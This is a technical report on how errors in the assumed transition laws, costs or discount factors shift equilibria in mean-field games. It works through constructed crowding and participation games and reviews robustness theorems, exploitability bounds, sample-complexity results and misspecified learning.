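Aydın and Saldi exclude such cases by requiring continuous convergence. The assumed laws pₙ converge continuously to p if

pₙ(· | xₙ, aₙ, μₙ) → p(· | x, a, μ) in W₁ whenever xₙ → x, aₙ → a and μₙ → μ.

Continuous convergence allows the state, the action and the population all to change while the model improves. In the example, efforts of 1/n approach zero, and the assumed chance of landing in the crowd is 0 at each of them. The true chance at zero effort is 0.8, so the convergence is not continuous. For continuous laws, the condition amounts to uniform convergence on every compact set, which in Euclidean space means every closed and bounded set. The ordinary error in θ satisfies the condition, because two laws with parameters θ and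 θ′ are at most |θ − θ′| apart in W₁.

Continuous convergence also requires the true law p to be continuous, even if every assumed model is exactly right (pₙ = p for all n). A game in which players' movements change abruptly when the crowd passes some threshold therefore fails this condition with no model error.

### The robustness theorem

Theorem 2 of Aydın and Saldi concerns a sequence of games that differ only in their transition laws. They call the limiting game "nominal". It plays the part of the true model here, although in robust control the word usually refers to the model the analyst works with. The theorem has five hypotheses:

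1. The state space is locally compact, meaning that every point has a compact region around it. Finite sets and ordinary Euclidean space qualify.
2. The assumed laws converge continuously to the true law in W₁.
3. The expected value of a certain function w in the next period also converges continuously. This function limits how fast costs can grow with the state.
4. The true model satisfies the smoothness assumptions behind the contraction theorem. Costs and movements change at limited rates, and the function that players minimise is strongly convex in the action.
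5. Value iteration converges in every assumed model and in the true one, and the true model has only one equilibrium.

If value iteration starts from the same guess (Q₀, μ₀) in all the models, then by the theorem the equilibria it finds in the assumed models converge to the true equilibrium. The Q-functions converge uniformly over actions, and the population distributions and the joint distributions of states and actions converge weakly.

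The third hypothesis matters only if costs are unbounded, since otherwise w can be a constant. Suppose that under pₙ a player in state 0 jumps to state n with probability 1/n², and that this jump never happens in the true model. The W₁ distance between the two laws is then 1/n, which vanishes as n grows. But if costs grow like x², the jump adds n²/n² = 1 to the expected cost for every n. The third hypothesis excludes this case by requiring the expected value of w to converge.

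The fourth hypothesis applies only to the true model. The assumed models can be rougher, as long as value iteration converges in them, which is useful when the assumed model is a coarse grid version of the true one. Aydın and Saldi point out, though, that guaranteeing convergence generally requires the assumed models to satisfy the contraction conditions too. An assumed model may also have several equilibria, and the common starting guess then determines which one the iteration finds.

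Theorem 2 applies to some games that the contraction theorem does not. With θ = 0.8, the crowding game fails the contraction condition but meets all of Theorem 2's conditions: value iteration converges, the costs and movements are smooth, and the game has one equilibrium.

### One round of value iteration

The proof begins by showing that a single round of value iteration depends continuously on the model. Suppose that before the round, the guesses (Qₙ, μₙ) in the assumed models are already converging to the guess (Q, μ) in the true one. The new value of action a in state x then differs between assumed model n and the true model by the sum of three terms:

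c(x, a, μₙ) − c(x, a, μ), because the models have different guesses about the population;

β Σ_y (Qₙ,min(y) − Q_min(y)) pₙ(y | x, a, μₙ), because they have different guesses about future costs;

β Σ_y Q_min(y) (pₙ(y | x, a, μₙ) − p(y | x, a, μ)), because they have different transition laws.

As n grows, the first term vanishes because the cost is continuous, the second because the old Q-functions converge, and the third because the laws converge continuously. The function w keeps the sums bounded when costs are unbounded.

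In the crowding game, we can compare θ = 0.79 with the true value of 0.8, starting both from Q = 0 and a crowd of 0.8. After one round the Q-functions are identical, because future costs were zero under both models, but the crowds are 0.79 and 0.80. In the second round, the first term is therefore 0.01 for a player in the crowded place, the second is zero, and the third is at most 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0072.

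The new Q-functions are therefore close. The next step of the round selects the action with the lowest Q-value, but two close functions can have minimisers that are far apart.

### Why the policies converge too

The distributions can converge even when the policies do not. Suppose two places, A and B, each hold half the population in every model. In the odd-numbered models, everyone in A makes full effort and everyone in B makes none. In the even-numbered models, this is reversed. Half the players make an effort in every model, but the policy keeps alternating and does not converge.

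Suppose the functions Fₙ(x, a) are strongly convex in a with a common constant, the set of actions is compact and convex, and Fₙ converges to F uniformly on compact sets. Then, by Lemma 4 of Aydın and Saldi, F is also strongly convex in a, and whenever xₙ → x, the minimiser of Fₙ(xₙ, ·) converges to the minimiser of F(x, ·).

A short calculation shows why strong convexity helps. Fix the state, and suppose that Fₙ and F never differ by more than ε. Let aₙ minimise Fₙ and let a* minimise F. Since aₙ is best for Fₙ, its value under F is at most 2ε above the minimum. But strong convexity with constant ρ makes F rise by at least ρ|a − a*|²/2 as one moves away from a*. Together these give

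|aₙ − a*| ≤ 2√(ε/ρ).

With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the two best actions are at most 0.02 apart. A smaller ρ, which means a flatter function, allows a bigger gap.

The second part of the lemma has weaker assumptions. The limit F must have a single minimiser in each state, but the functions Fₙ may have several, and players may mix among them in any way. The proof uses the joint distribution of states and actions. In model n, all of its mass lies on pairs (x, a) with a optimal for Fₙ. Aydın and Saldi show that in the limit all of the mass lies on pairs that are optimal for F. Since each state has only one such action, the limit distribution determines the policy wherever there are players.

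The lemma cannot handle ties in the limit. In the crowding game with linear effort costs, players are indifferent when half of them are in the crowded place. A model error that understates the cost of effort by 0.001 per unit makes everyone choose full effort, and one that overstates it makes everyone choose none.

Aydın and colleagues reuse the lemma for games in which behaviour changes over time, applying it to the Q-functions at successive dates instead of those of successive models. When these Q-functions converge, the lemma shows that the policies do too.

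### From one round to every round

Once the Q-functions and best actions are known to converge, the last step of the round is to update the population distribution. In model n, the new distribution depends on the transition law, the action players choose in each state, and the old distribution, all of which vary with n. Continuous convergence allows all three to vary at once, so the new distributions converge. The next round therefore starts from converging guesses, and by induction convergence holds after any fixed number of rounds.

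The table shows the share of players in the crowded place when value iteration starts from Q = 0 and a share of 0.8.

| Round | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.79 | θ = 0.8 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.341 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 0.547 | 0.599 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.454 | 0.452 |
| limit | 0.486 | 0.506 | 0.508 |

The induction shows that every numbered row converges to its right-hand entry as θ approaches 0.8. By the fifth hypothesis, every column converges to its bottom entry. The theorem is about the bottom row, whose convergence doesn't follow from these two facts alone.

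### Exchanging the two limits

To reach the bottom row, Aydın and Saldi split the error into three parts. Write Qₖ for the Q-function after k rounds in the true model and Q* for its limit, and add a superscript n for assumed model n. Then

|Q*ⁿ − Q*| ≤ |Q*ⁿ − Qₖⁿ| + |Qₖⁿ − Qₖ| + |Qₖ − Q*|.

The last term is the error from stopping after k rounds in the true model, which is small once k is large. For any fixed k, the middle term is small once n is large, by the induction. The first term is the error from stopping after k rounds in assumed model n. Value iteration converges in each model, so for each n some k makes this term small. But the argument works only if a single k does so for all large n. If the number of rounds required keeps growing as the models improve, there may be no such k.

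The proof in the 2023 preprint treats this term as vanishing along with the others, but its hypotheses do not include the uniformity needed to justify that. The problem doesn't arise in the crowding game, because the distance from equilibrium shrinks every two rounds by the factor βλθ², which is at most 0.576 for every θ up to 0.8. More generally, the problem is avoided if all the assumed models are contractions with the same factor κ below 1, with distance measured the same way in each. The error after k rounds is then at most a constant times κᵏ in every model.

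On a compact state space, the conclusion also holds without uniformity. Every sequence of distributions on a compact space has a convergent subsequence. If a subsequence of the assumed models' equilibria converges, its limit satisfies both equilibrium conditions in the true model, because everything in those conditions is continuous. The true model has only one equilibrium, so every convergent subsequence converges to that equilibrium, and therefore the whole sequence does too.

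On an unbounded state space, the conclusion can fail, as this constructed counterexample illustrates. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Effort a costs a²/2 and has no effect, so every player chooses a = 0. In the true model, every player moves to state 0 and stays there. Assumed model n differs only in states 0 and n. A player in state 0 jumps to state n with probability 1/n³, and a player in state n returns to state 0 with probability 1/n⁴.

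These models satisfy all five hypotheses. In state 0 the assumed and true laws are 1/n² apart in W₁. In state n they differ almost completely, but continuous convergence only concerns behavior near each fixed state, and state n lies beyond any fixed state once n is large enough. Value iteration converges in every model. Yet everyone is in state 0 in the true equilibrium, while the model's equilibrium puts a share n/(n + 1) in state n, which is 91% for n = 10 and tends to 100%.

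If all players start in state 0, then after k rounds at most a fraction k/n³ of them have reached state n. For any fixed k, this fraction goes to 0 as n grows, so each round looks increasingly like a round of the true model. But the population takes on the order of n³ rounds to get near its equilibrium, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for all the models.

The problem comes entirely from players who escape to ever more distant states, and a drift condition would prevent this. Suppose that w grows without bound in the distant states, and that in every assumed model its expected value next period is at most κw(x) + b, with the same κ below 1 and the same constant b. Then the average of w in a stationary distribution is at most b/(1 − κ), which limits how many players can be far away. Under this condition, players in distant states tend to come back. Industry models often have this property,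 for example because product quality depreciates.

The version in *Mathematics of Operations Research* (2025) has the same abstract as the preprint, but its reference list also includes a textbook on Γ-convergence, a type of convergence for functions that is designed to make their minimisers converge too. This suggests that Aydın and Saldi partly revised the argument about best actions, which is separate from the question of uniformity.

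### Stopping after finitely many rounds

In practice, value iteration stops after finitely many rounds, so there are two errors, one from the wrong model and one from stopping early. Theorem 3 covers both under the hypotheses of Theorem 2 and the further assumption that each state has a unique best action in each assumed model's equilibrium. Then for any ε > 0, running enough rounds on an accurate enough model gives a policy and a distribution that are both within ε of the true equilibrium in W₁. Aydın and Saldi call such a pair an ε-near mean-field equilibrium. Here ε bounds the pair's distance from the equilibrium, whereas in an ε-Nash equilibrium it bounds how much a player could gain by deviating.

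The proof bounds the distance from the unfinished computation to the true equilibrium by the sum of its distance to the assumed model's equilibrium and the distance between the two equilibria. More rounds reduce only the first distance. In the crowding game with θ = 0.79, starting as in the table, every share from round 12 onwards is within 0.01 of the true 0.508. With θ = 0.7, the shares settle at 0.486, which is 0.022 below the true share.

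Theorem 3 makes robustness computable, but it does not give the number of rounds or the accuracy needed for a particular ε. An analyst should choose the model before the number of rounds, since a better model may need more rounds.

Aydın and colleagues later found another way to compare two models. Their results imply that if two games have close finite-horizon equilibria, their stationary equilibria are also close. This requires the same conditions as their method of approximating a stationary equilibrium by long finite-horizon games.

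### Wrong costs and wrong discount factors

Theorem 5 is the most general of these results. It allows errors in the costs and the discount factor as well as the transition law. The costs cₙ must converge continuously to c, the laws pₙ to p, and the discount factors βₙ to β. The true model must also have a unique equilibrium, in which players always have a unique best action. Then any choice of equilibria, one from each assumed model, converges to the true equilibrium. The equilibria can be found by any method, so the theorem doesn't require an algorithm to converge.

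This covers the crowding game with λ = 2, where value iteration ends in a cycle, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. With β = 0.9 and θ = 0.8, the true equilibrium has a crowd of 0.372. An analyst who has all three parameters slightly wrong, for example β = 0.88, λ = 1.9 and θ = 0.78, would predict 0.387. The prediction approaches 0.372 as the three estimates approach their true values.

The proof adds one step to the subsequence argument for compact spaces. For a fixed population, finding the best Q-function is an ordinary control problem, and each round of value iteration multiplies the error in Q by about the discount factor. Since the discount factors converge to β, a single bound below 1 works for all the models from some point on. Discounting therefore gives the Q-functions the uniform convergence across models that the full iteration lacked, but the proof still needs compactness for the distributions.

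For unbounded state spaces, Aydın and Saldi assume that w is a moment function, which grows without limit outside compact sets, and that its expected value next period is at most αw(x), with αβₙ below 1. In the preprint, they call it straightforward that this keeps the equilibrium distributions from spreading out to infinity. However, α cannot be below 1, because w is at least 1 everywhere and its expected value would otherwise shrink towards zero over time. With α at or above 1, the bound does not limit the average of w in a stationary distribution. The counterexample above also satisfies the hypotheses of Theorem 5, with w(x) = 1 + x, α = 1.01 and n at least 10. The drift condition would again be enough to repair the theorem, which needs no repair on compact state spaces.

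With Theorem 5, we may know that the equilibria of increasingly accurate models approach the true one, yet have no method for computing any of them. Aydın and Saldi write that the theorem "may lack practical application" unless something else guarantees that value iteration converges.

Both theorems require the true equilibrium to be unique. Without uniqueness, the subsequence argument still shows that every limit point of the assumed models' equilibria is a true equilibrium, but different subsequences may converge to different ones. Dianetti, Nendel and colleagues (2024), in *Pasting of Equilibria and Donsker-type Results for Mean Field Games*, face the same limitation when they approximate a continuous-time game by discrete-time games with shrinking time steps. In general, they prove convergence only along a subsequence, to some equilibrium of the continuous-time game. When the costs satisfy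 Lasry–Lions monotonicity, they prove full convergence at a sharp rate.

An analyst who doesn't know the true model can't check the assumption that its equilibrium is unique. But Theorem 5 doesn't depend on which model is the true one, so the limiting game can be the model the analyst assumed, and the sequence can consist of possible true models. The analyst can then check uniqueness in a model that is fully known. If the state space is compact, every equilibrium of every possible true model close enough to the assumed one is close to the computed equilibrium. For the analyst who assumed θ = 0.7, this guarantees a crowd near 0.486 if the true θ is close enough to 0.7, but it doesn't establish whether 0.8 is close enough.

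## How far can the equilibrium move, and what does the error cost?

The analyst of the crowding game needs a numerical bound to decide whether θ = 0.7 is close enough to 0.8. A short argument gives such a bound whenever the true model's equilibrium map is a contraction.

### A bound from a single round

Let T be the map that turns one guess at the equilibrium into the next in the true model, and let T̂ be the same map in the assumed model. Their fixed points are the true equilibrium z* and the assumed one ẑ. Suppose T shrinks distances by a factor q below 1, and suppose that a single round starting from ẑ gives results at most δ apart in the two models. Then

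d(ẑ, z*) = d(T̂(ẑ), T(z*)) ≤ d(T̂(ẑ), T(ẑ)) + d(T(ẑ), T(z*)) ≤ δ + q·d(ẑ, z*),

and therefore

d(ẑ, z*) ≤ δ/(1 − q).

The assumed map need not be a contraction, and the two models may differ by any amount away from ẑ. This follows directly from the triangle inequality and is not a published theorem about mean-field games.

In the crowding game with β = 0.9 and λ = 1, an expected crowd of m leads to an actual crowd of 0.8 − 0.576m in the true model. The assumed model's equilibrium is 0.486, and one round of the true model moves it to 0.520. So δ is 0.034, q is 0.576, and the bound on the equilibrium shift is 0.034/0.424 ≈ 0.081. The actual shift is only 0.022.

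The bound is nearly four times too large because it uses only the size of the feedback, not its sign, and so adds up all the corrections as if they pointed the same way. A larger expected crowd makes players try harder, which shrinks the actual crowd, so the first correction overshoots and each later one partly reverses the one before. The total shift is 0.034/(1 + 0.576). If a larger expected crowd raised the actual crowd by the same factor, the bound would be exact.

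This calculation used the true θ, which the analyst doesn't know, but the argument also works with the two models exchanged. Suppose the analyst assumes θ = 0.7 and is confident that the true value lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The assumed map has q = 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.441, and for any θ in that range the two maps differ by at most 0.1 at every m. The true equilibrium is therefore within 0.1/0.559 ≈ 0.179 of the assumed equilibrium, 0.486, so it lies between 0.307 and 0.665. The maps differ by less than 0.1 on that interval, so the analyst can recompute δ there and get a narrower interval. Repeating this reduces the bound on the distance to about 0.098. The actual equilibria for these values of θ range from 0.453 to 0.508.

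### What goes into δ

In a general game, each round updates both the Q-function and the population, and the wrong law of motion affects both updates. Let τ be the largest W₁ distance between the assumed and true laws over all states and actions, with the population at its assumed equilibrium.

The updated Q-functions differ only because the two models average the same future costs over different next states. Aydın and Saldi's constants limit how fast the optimal cost changes between states, to L₂/(1 − βK₂) per unit of distance. The error in the Q-update is therefore at most

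β · L₂/(1 − βK₂) · τ.

With the constants of the assumed crowding game (L₂ = 1, K₂ = 0.7 and τ = 0.1), this is 0.243. The largest actual error is 0.044, because a player's cost is only 0.486 higher in the crowded place than in the quiet one, and the difference lasts only one period.

The updated populations can differ by up to τ even if players act identically in both models. If the best action also shifts by s, the difference is at most τ + K₁s. In the crowding game, these two effects have opposite signs. At the assumed effort, the share of the population in the crowded place is 0.069 higher under the true law, but players who use the true law also exert more effort, which lowers the share by 0.035 and leaves the difference of 0.034 found above.

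The bound on s depends on what is known about the function that players minimise. The previous section derived a bound of 2√(η/ρ) when the assumed and true functions differ by at most η and the true one is strongly convex with constant ρ. If both are strongly convex with constant ρ, the same reasoning gives √(2η/ρ), and no better bound is possible from the difference in values alone. For example, the function a²/2, for efforts between 0 and 1, is lowest at a = 0. Adding an error that falls steadily from 0.0002 at a = 0 to −0.0002 at a = 0.02 and stays there moves the lowest point to 0.02, which equals the bound and is a hundred times the error in value.

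The bound on the shift is much smaller if the slopes are close too. If they differ by at most g and both minimisers are interior, the true slope at the assumed best action is at most g in size, because the assumed slope there is zero. Strong convexity makes the true slope grow by at least ρ per unit of distance from the true best action, so the two actions are at most g/ρ apart. *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games* (2019) uses this argument to compare best actions against two populations in one model, and it carries over to two models. In the crowding game, the slope bound is 0.044, which is exactly the shift in effort, while the bound from values alone is 0.30.

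How quickly the shift shrinks as the model improves depends on how the analyst built the model. A wrong parameter in a smooth formula usually makes the errors in values and slopes proportional, so halving the parameter error halves the shift. This need not hold if the analyst estimates the law separately at each effort level, because the errors at neighbouring levels are unrelated and the estimated slope can be far off. In the worst case, cutting the error in values by a factor of 100 reduces the shift in the best action only tenfold.

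### The population that a wrong policy produces

So far, this report has compared two equilibria. If players in the true model follow the policy computed from the wrong model, the result is a third population.

| | Share in crowded place | Effort | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the assumed model | 0.486 | 0.306 | 2.83 |
| Wrong policy in the true model | 0.555 | 0.306 | 3.55 |
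| True equilibrium | 0.508 | 0.365 | 3.24 |

The prediction is below the true equilibrium, but the outcome is above it because players who underestimate θ see less reason to make an effort, and under the true law more of them end up in the crowd than they expected. If only the analyst is wrong and the players know the true law, the outcome is 0.508. If the players rely on the analyst's model, it is 0.555, at least until they notice that the crowd is larger than predicted.

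*Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games* bounds the effect of a wrong policy on the population. If the policy is within ε of the equilibrium policy in every state, the population it produces is within K₁ε/(1 − C₁) of the equilibrium population. C₁ combines the sensitivities of the law and of the best action, and must be below 1. The paper defines K₁ using a different distance from the one Aydın and Saldi use. The crowding game with θ = 0.8 does not satisfy C₁ < 1, but the effect is easy to calculate directly: effort is 0.059 too low, which adds 0.8 × 0.059 ≈ 0.048 to the crowd.

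Exploitability, the usual measure of a wrong policy's cost, is the most that one player could gain by deviating alone. Against a crowd of 0.555, a player who knew the true law would make an effort of 0.400 instead of 0.306 and save about 0.044 out of 3.55, or 1.2%. The gain is small because costs are nearly flat around the best effort. It equals half the squared difference in effort, added up over time, so an analyst who assumed θ = 0.75 would leave a gain of only 0.011.

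Each player's cost is 3.55, compared with 3.24 at the true equilibrium. This population-wide loss of 0.31 is seven times what a single deviator could save, and it shrinks more slowly as the model improves, to 0.14 with θ = 0.75. Players ignore the crowding their effort choices impose on others, so a shortfall in everyone's effort has a first-order cost that no individual has a reason to correct.

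For the same reason, some errors help. If players believe that θ is 0.9, they make an effort of 0.422, the crowd falls to 0.463 and everyone's cost is only 3.03. One player could still lower their cost by 0.039 by making less effort. Exploitability is almost as high as when the error made everyone worse off, so a low value means that players have little reason to deviate, not that they are doing well.

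### How patience multiplies an error

A cost of 1 in every period adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − β), often called the effective horizon. With β = 0.9 the horizon is 10, so a saving of 0.0044 per period adds up to 0.044. With β = 0.99 it is 100, and the same mistake about θ lets a deviator save about 0.50, which is only 1.5% of a total cost of about 34. The shift in the equilibrium crowd falls slightly, from 0.022 with β = 0.9 to 0.018 with β = 0.99.

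General bounds on how far the equilibrium can move get looser as players become more patient, whether or not the equilibrium actually moves farther. When the map updates a Q-function and a population together, it shrinks an error in Q that is the same everywhere only by the factor β, so q is at least β and 1/(1 − q) is at least the effective horizon. In the crowding game, an error in Q of about 0.03 in one round builds up to 0.29, but most of this raises the cost of every action equally and so doesn't affect what players do.

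The effective horizon can also enter twice. Suppose a player earns 1 per period until an accident happens and loses 1 every period afterwards. A nearly free precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% per period, but a player with the wrong model doesn't take it. With β = 0.99, this player's expected total is 0.5 instead of 33.8. The probability is off by only 0.005, but an accident lowers the total by about 100 because its effect is permanent, and the player runs the extra risk every period until it happens. The bound on the Q-update accounts for this lasting effect through the factor 1/(1 − βK₂), which is large when a player's state today strongly affects their later states.

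*Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games* avoids the second factor by assuming that the sensitivities are limited. By its Theorem 11, if all players use a policy within ε of the equilibrium policy, no player can gain more by deviating than a constant times ε/(1 − β), plus a term that vanishes as the number of players grows.

### Models estimated from data

Huang, Yardim and He (2023), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much data it takes to make the gain from deviating small in games that end after H periods. They assume that the true law belongs to a known, finite class, and that laws and rewards change at a limited rate with the population. The learner chooses a policy for the whole population and watches one player, who may follow a different policy.

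The algorithm keeps the candidate models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. It picks one at random and computes its equilibrium policy. It then searches the remaining candidates for the deviation that appears most profitable, and collects new data from a player who follows the policy and from one who tries the deviation.

A lemma that bounds exploitability under a wrong model shows why data on the deviation matter. The gain from a given deviation differs between two models by at most the errors in the law along the deviator's path, plus a multiple of the errors along a conforming player's path. No deviation gains anything in an equilibrium of the assumed model, so these errors limit what a deviation can gain in the true model. Even large errors about situations that neither player reaches do not affect this bound.

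The amount of data needed grows like 1/ε², where ε is the permitted gain and total rewards are at most 1. It also contains the factor

(((1 + L_T)^H − 1)/L_T)²,

where L_T is the rate at which the law changes with the population. With L_T = 0.5 and 20 periods, this factor is about 44 million, because an early error in the population can grow by half every period. If instead every policy brings different populations closer together by a factor L_Γ below 1, the factor becomes (1 + L_T/(1 − L_Γ))², which is about 12 for L_Γ = 0.8.

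Huang, He and Krause (2024), in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games...*, removed the exponential factor without assuming such a contraction. They show that if two models nearly agree when everyone follows an equilibrium policy of one of them, then that policy is also an approximate equilibrium of the other. The learner therefore doesn't need to know how the law behaves for every possible population. Their algorithm looks for policies whose data will either rule out at least half of the remaining candidates or confirm an approximate equilibrium. The number of observed paths it needs is at most of order

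(H⁷/ε²) · (1 + L_r H)² · D · log³(|M|/p),

up to further logarithmic factors. L_r is the rate at which rewards change with the population, |M| is the number of candidate models and p is the permitted chance of failure. D measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart. With finitely many states and actions, D is at most the number of states times the number of actions.

Doubling the horizon still multiplies the H⁷ factor alone by 128. The logarithm of |M| can also be large. If the law can depend on the population in any gradual way, covering the possibilities can take so many candidates that even the logarithm is exponential in the number of states and actions. This doesn't happen when the law is a formula with a few unknown parameters. The result also depends on looking for an equilibrium. Huang, He and Krause prove that finding the best policy for the population as a whole can take exponentially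 many samples in the number of states, because a better outcome might exist at a population the learner has never seen.

Both results are for finite horizons, and both concern how much data is needed, not computing time. For regularised games with small enough sensitivities, Aydın and colleagues bound the distance between finite-horizon and stationary equilibria by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. An analyst could then learn a long finite game and use its equilibrium to approximate the stationary one. But the data guarantees only limit the gain from deviating, and a policy for which that gain is small may not be close to an equilibrium.

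Work on the discounted stationary problem makes stronger assumptions. *Oracle-Free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games Along a Single Sample Path* (uz Zaman, Koppel and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that estimates the law by counting the moves of one player who never restarts. As it does so, it learns a Q-function quickly and adjusts its estimate of the population slowly. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to get within ε of equilibrium, so ten times the accuracy takes 10,000 times the data. The proof requires a contraction and a way for the player to get from any state to any other. The algorithm finds the equilibrium of a smoothed game.

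In a test on a five-by-five grid with β = 0.7 and episodes of 50,000 steps, the estimates settled within 300 episodes. The learner does not need to observe the other players, but it does need an environment that responds to its current estimate of the population, such as a simulator, because each move in the algorithm comes from the law evaluated at that estimate.

A different algorithm, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025), needs at most about 1/ε⁶ interactions in the discounted setting. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) covers players who care about their long-run average reward, and its proof resembles the δ/(1 − q) argument. It measures the error in the estimated law by summing the absolute errors in the probabilities. With N observations of each state-action pair, the expected error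 is at most √(|S|/N), where |S| is the number of states. The proof then carries this one-step error through a contraction. With two states and 10,000 observations of each pair, the bound is 0.014, so the expected error in the probability of landing in either state is at most 0.007.

### When no candidate model is true

All these guarantees fail if the true law is not among the candidates. More data then leads players to the candidate that fits best, which may depend on how they behave. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this situation in which each player's strategy is optimal given the player's beliefs, and those beliefs include only the candidates closest to the truth. The closest candidates minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(Q/Q_φ) over outcomes drawn from the true distribution Q, where Q_φ is the candidate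 distribution. This average gives more weight to actions that the player takes more often.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it need not settle down. If the candidates include the truth and the data single out one distribution, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

The same economists extended the idea to a single decision-maker with a changing state in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015). Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, works through one of their examples, in which a worker chooses between high and low effort on a task. High effort costs c and guarantees success. With low effort, success is more likely after a success than after a failure, but the worker believes that the previous outcome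 doesn't matter.

Suppose c = 0.4 and low effort succeeds 70% of the time after a success and 30% after a failure. The best rule is to work hard only after a failure, which earns 0.68 per period on average. In the Berk–Nash equilibrium, the worker concludes that low effort succeeds 60% of the time, so both effort levels look equally good. The worker then chooses low effort 62.5% of the time, regardless of the last outcome, and earns 0.60 per period on average.

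Ghosh also gives a general bound on what a wrong model costs a decision-maker:

(2βm₀(1 − e^(−k)) + m₁γ)/(1 − β).

Here m₀ and m₁ bound the payoff and its slope in the action, γ is the largest difference between the two policies, and k bounds the divergence between the true laws of movement under each policy. This bound can be too small because it has only one factor of 1/(1 − β). In the accident example with a nearly free precaution, the bound is about 0.4 but the loss is 33. One way to repair the bound is to divide its first term by 1 − β once more and replace 1 − e^(−k) with the total variation distance between the two laws.

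Existing versions for large populations cover only parts of the problem. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) proves that approximate Berk–Nash equilibria exist in games with a continuum of players. Those players choose once, with no state that changes over time, and they misjudge how others behave. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) has changing states but a finite number of players. Each player treats everything they observe as the state of an ordinary single-player problem, ignoring that other players are also learning, and the paper defines a "subjective equilibrium" in terms of what such players learn.

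The crowding game can show what a stationary mean-field version would look like. Suppose the true chance of landing in the crowded place is 0.8(1 − a), but players believe it is φ(1 − a/2) and estimate φ from experience. They think effort can at most halve the risk, so no positive φ makes their model true. Their best effort is βφλm/2. When everyone makes the same effort, the best-fitting φ matches the observed frequency exactly, so

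φ(1 − a/2) = 0.8(1 − a) = m.

With β = 0.9 and λ = 1, the solution has effort a ≈ 0.203, φ ≈ 0.71 and crowd m ≈ 0.637, whereas the crowd in the true equilibrium is 0.508. A player who knew the true law would more than double their effort, to 0.459, and reduce their total cost of 4.27 by 0.33. But the players' model predicts the crowd perfectly, and more data from the same effort would only confirm it. The players would have to try other effort levels to find out that their model is wrong.

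## When does a small model error cause a large change?

In the crowding game, a place becomes less attractive as it fills up, which steadies the population. But many things, such as messaging apps and marketplaces, become more useful as more people use them. Games of this kind can have several equilibria, and a small change in the model can make some of them disappear.

### A participation game

The following game is another constructed example. State 1 means taking part in something, such as an online marketplace, and state 0 means staying out. A player who makes effort a, between 0 and 1, takes part next period with probability θa. If a share m of players take part, the cost per period is

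x(0.3 − 2m) + a²/2,

plus a constant that keeps costs from being negative and has no effect on decisions. Taking part is a burden when m is below 0.15 and a benefit when it is above. Today's state again has no bearing on tomorrow's, so with β = 0.9 the best effort is

a = 0.9θ(2m − 0.3),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Consistency requires m = θa.

For θ = 0.83 there are three equilibria. One is m = 0, because nobody wants to take part if nobody else does. Another is m = 0.83, where everyone makes full effort. The formula then gives a best effort of 1.016, which is above the maximum of 1, so full effort is optimal. The third is in between, at m ≈ 0.775 with an effort of 0.934.

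For θ = 0.82, full effort would give m = 0.82, but the best effort is then only 0.989. Slightly fewer players take part, which makes taking part less attractive, which lowers effort again. If players respond each period to the participation they have just seen, starting from 83%, the shares are

0.83, 0.82, 0.811, 0.800, 0.787, …

Participation is still 62% after ten periods but reaches zero after 17, and m = 0 is the only equilibrium. An analyst who assumes θ = 0.83 when the true value is 0.82 can therefore predict 83% participation when equilibrium participation is zero.

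As θ falls, the middle equilibrium rises until it merges with the high one at θ ≈ 0.8241, and below that value neither exists. The analyst would not have learned this from a local sensitivity check, because the high equilibrium is m = θ, so a change of 0.01 in θ appears to move it by 0.01.

This is consistent with Aydın and Saldi's robustness theorem, because the true model has a unique equilibrium and any assumed θ below 0.8241 gives the correct prediction of zero. But the prediction fails if the analyst overestimates θ by more than about 0.004.

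The prediction of 83% is also less wrong than it looks. If θ is 0.82 and everyone makes full effort anyway, a player who deviates alone saves only about 0.0006 in total discounted cost, while everyone is better off by about 6 than with no participation. So participation of 82% is very nearly an equilibrium, and whether it lasts depends on whether players respond to such tiny incentives.

### Which equilibria survive an error

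When θ is exactly at the merging point, about 0.8241, the game has two equilibria, at 0 and 0.824. Models with a slightly higher θ have equilibria near both, but models with a slightly lower θ have an equilibrium only at 0.

This one-sidedness is general. Given continuity and compactness, the subsequence argument described earlier shows that limits of equilibria are equilibria of the limiting model, a property called upper semicontinuity of the set of equilibria. So if the error is small enough, every equilibrium of the wrong model is close to a true one, but the wrong model can still lack an equilibrium near some of the true ones.

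An equilibrium is essential if every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium close to it. Two games are close if their transition rates and rewards are close for every state, action and population. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* (Neumann, 2020) proves that, in discounted games in continuous time with finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium is essential if it is the only one. This is because nearby games also have equilibria, and those must be close to an equilibrium of the original game.

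Neumann also shows that games with only essential equilibria are typical, in the topological sense that they form a residual set, which here is also dense. An arbitrarily small change can therefore turn any game into one of them. However, an analyst needs to know how far a particular game is from the nearest bad case, which this result doesn't provide. In the participation game with θ = 0.83, for example, all three equilibria survive sufficiently small errors, but two of them disappear if θ falls by 0.006.

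*Generic Properties of First Order Mean Field Games* (2022) constructs games without random noise that have two equilibria, both of which persist when the game changes slightly. Non-uniqueness therefore holds on an open set of games, so it is not a rare coincidence.

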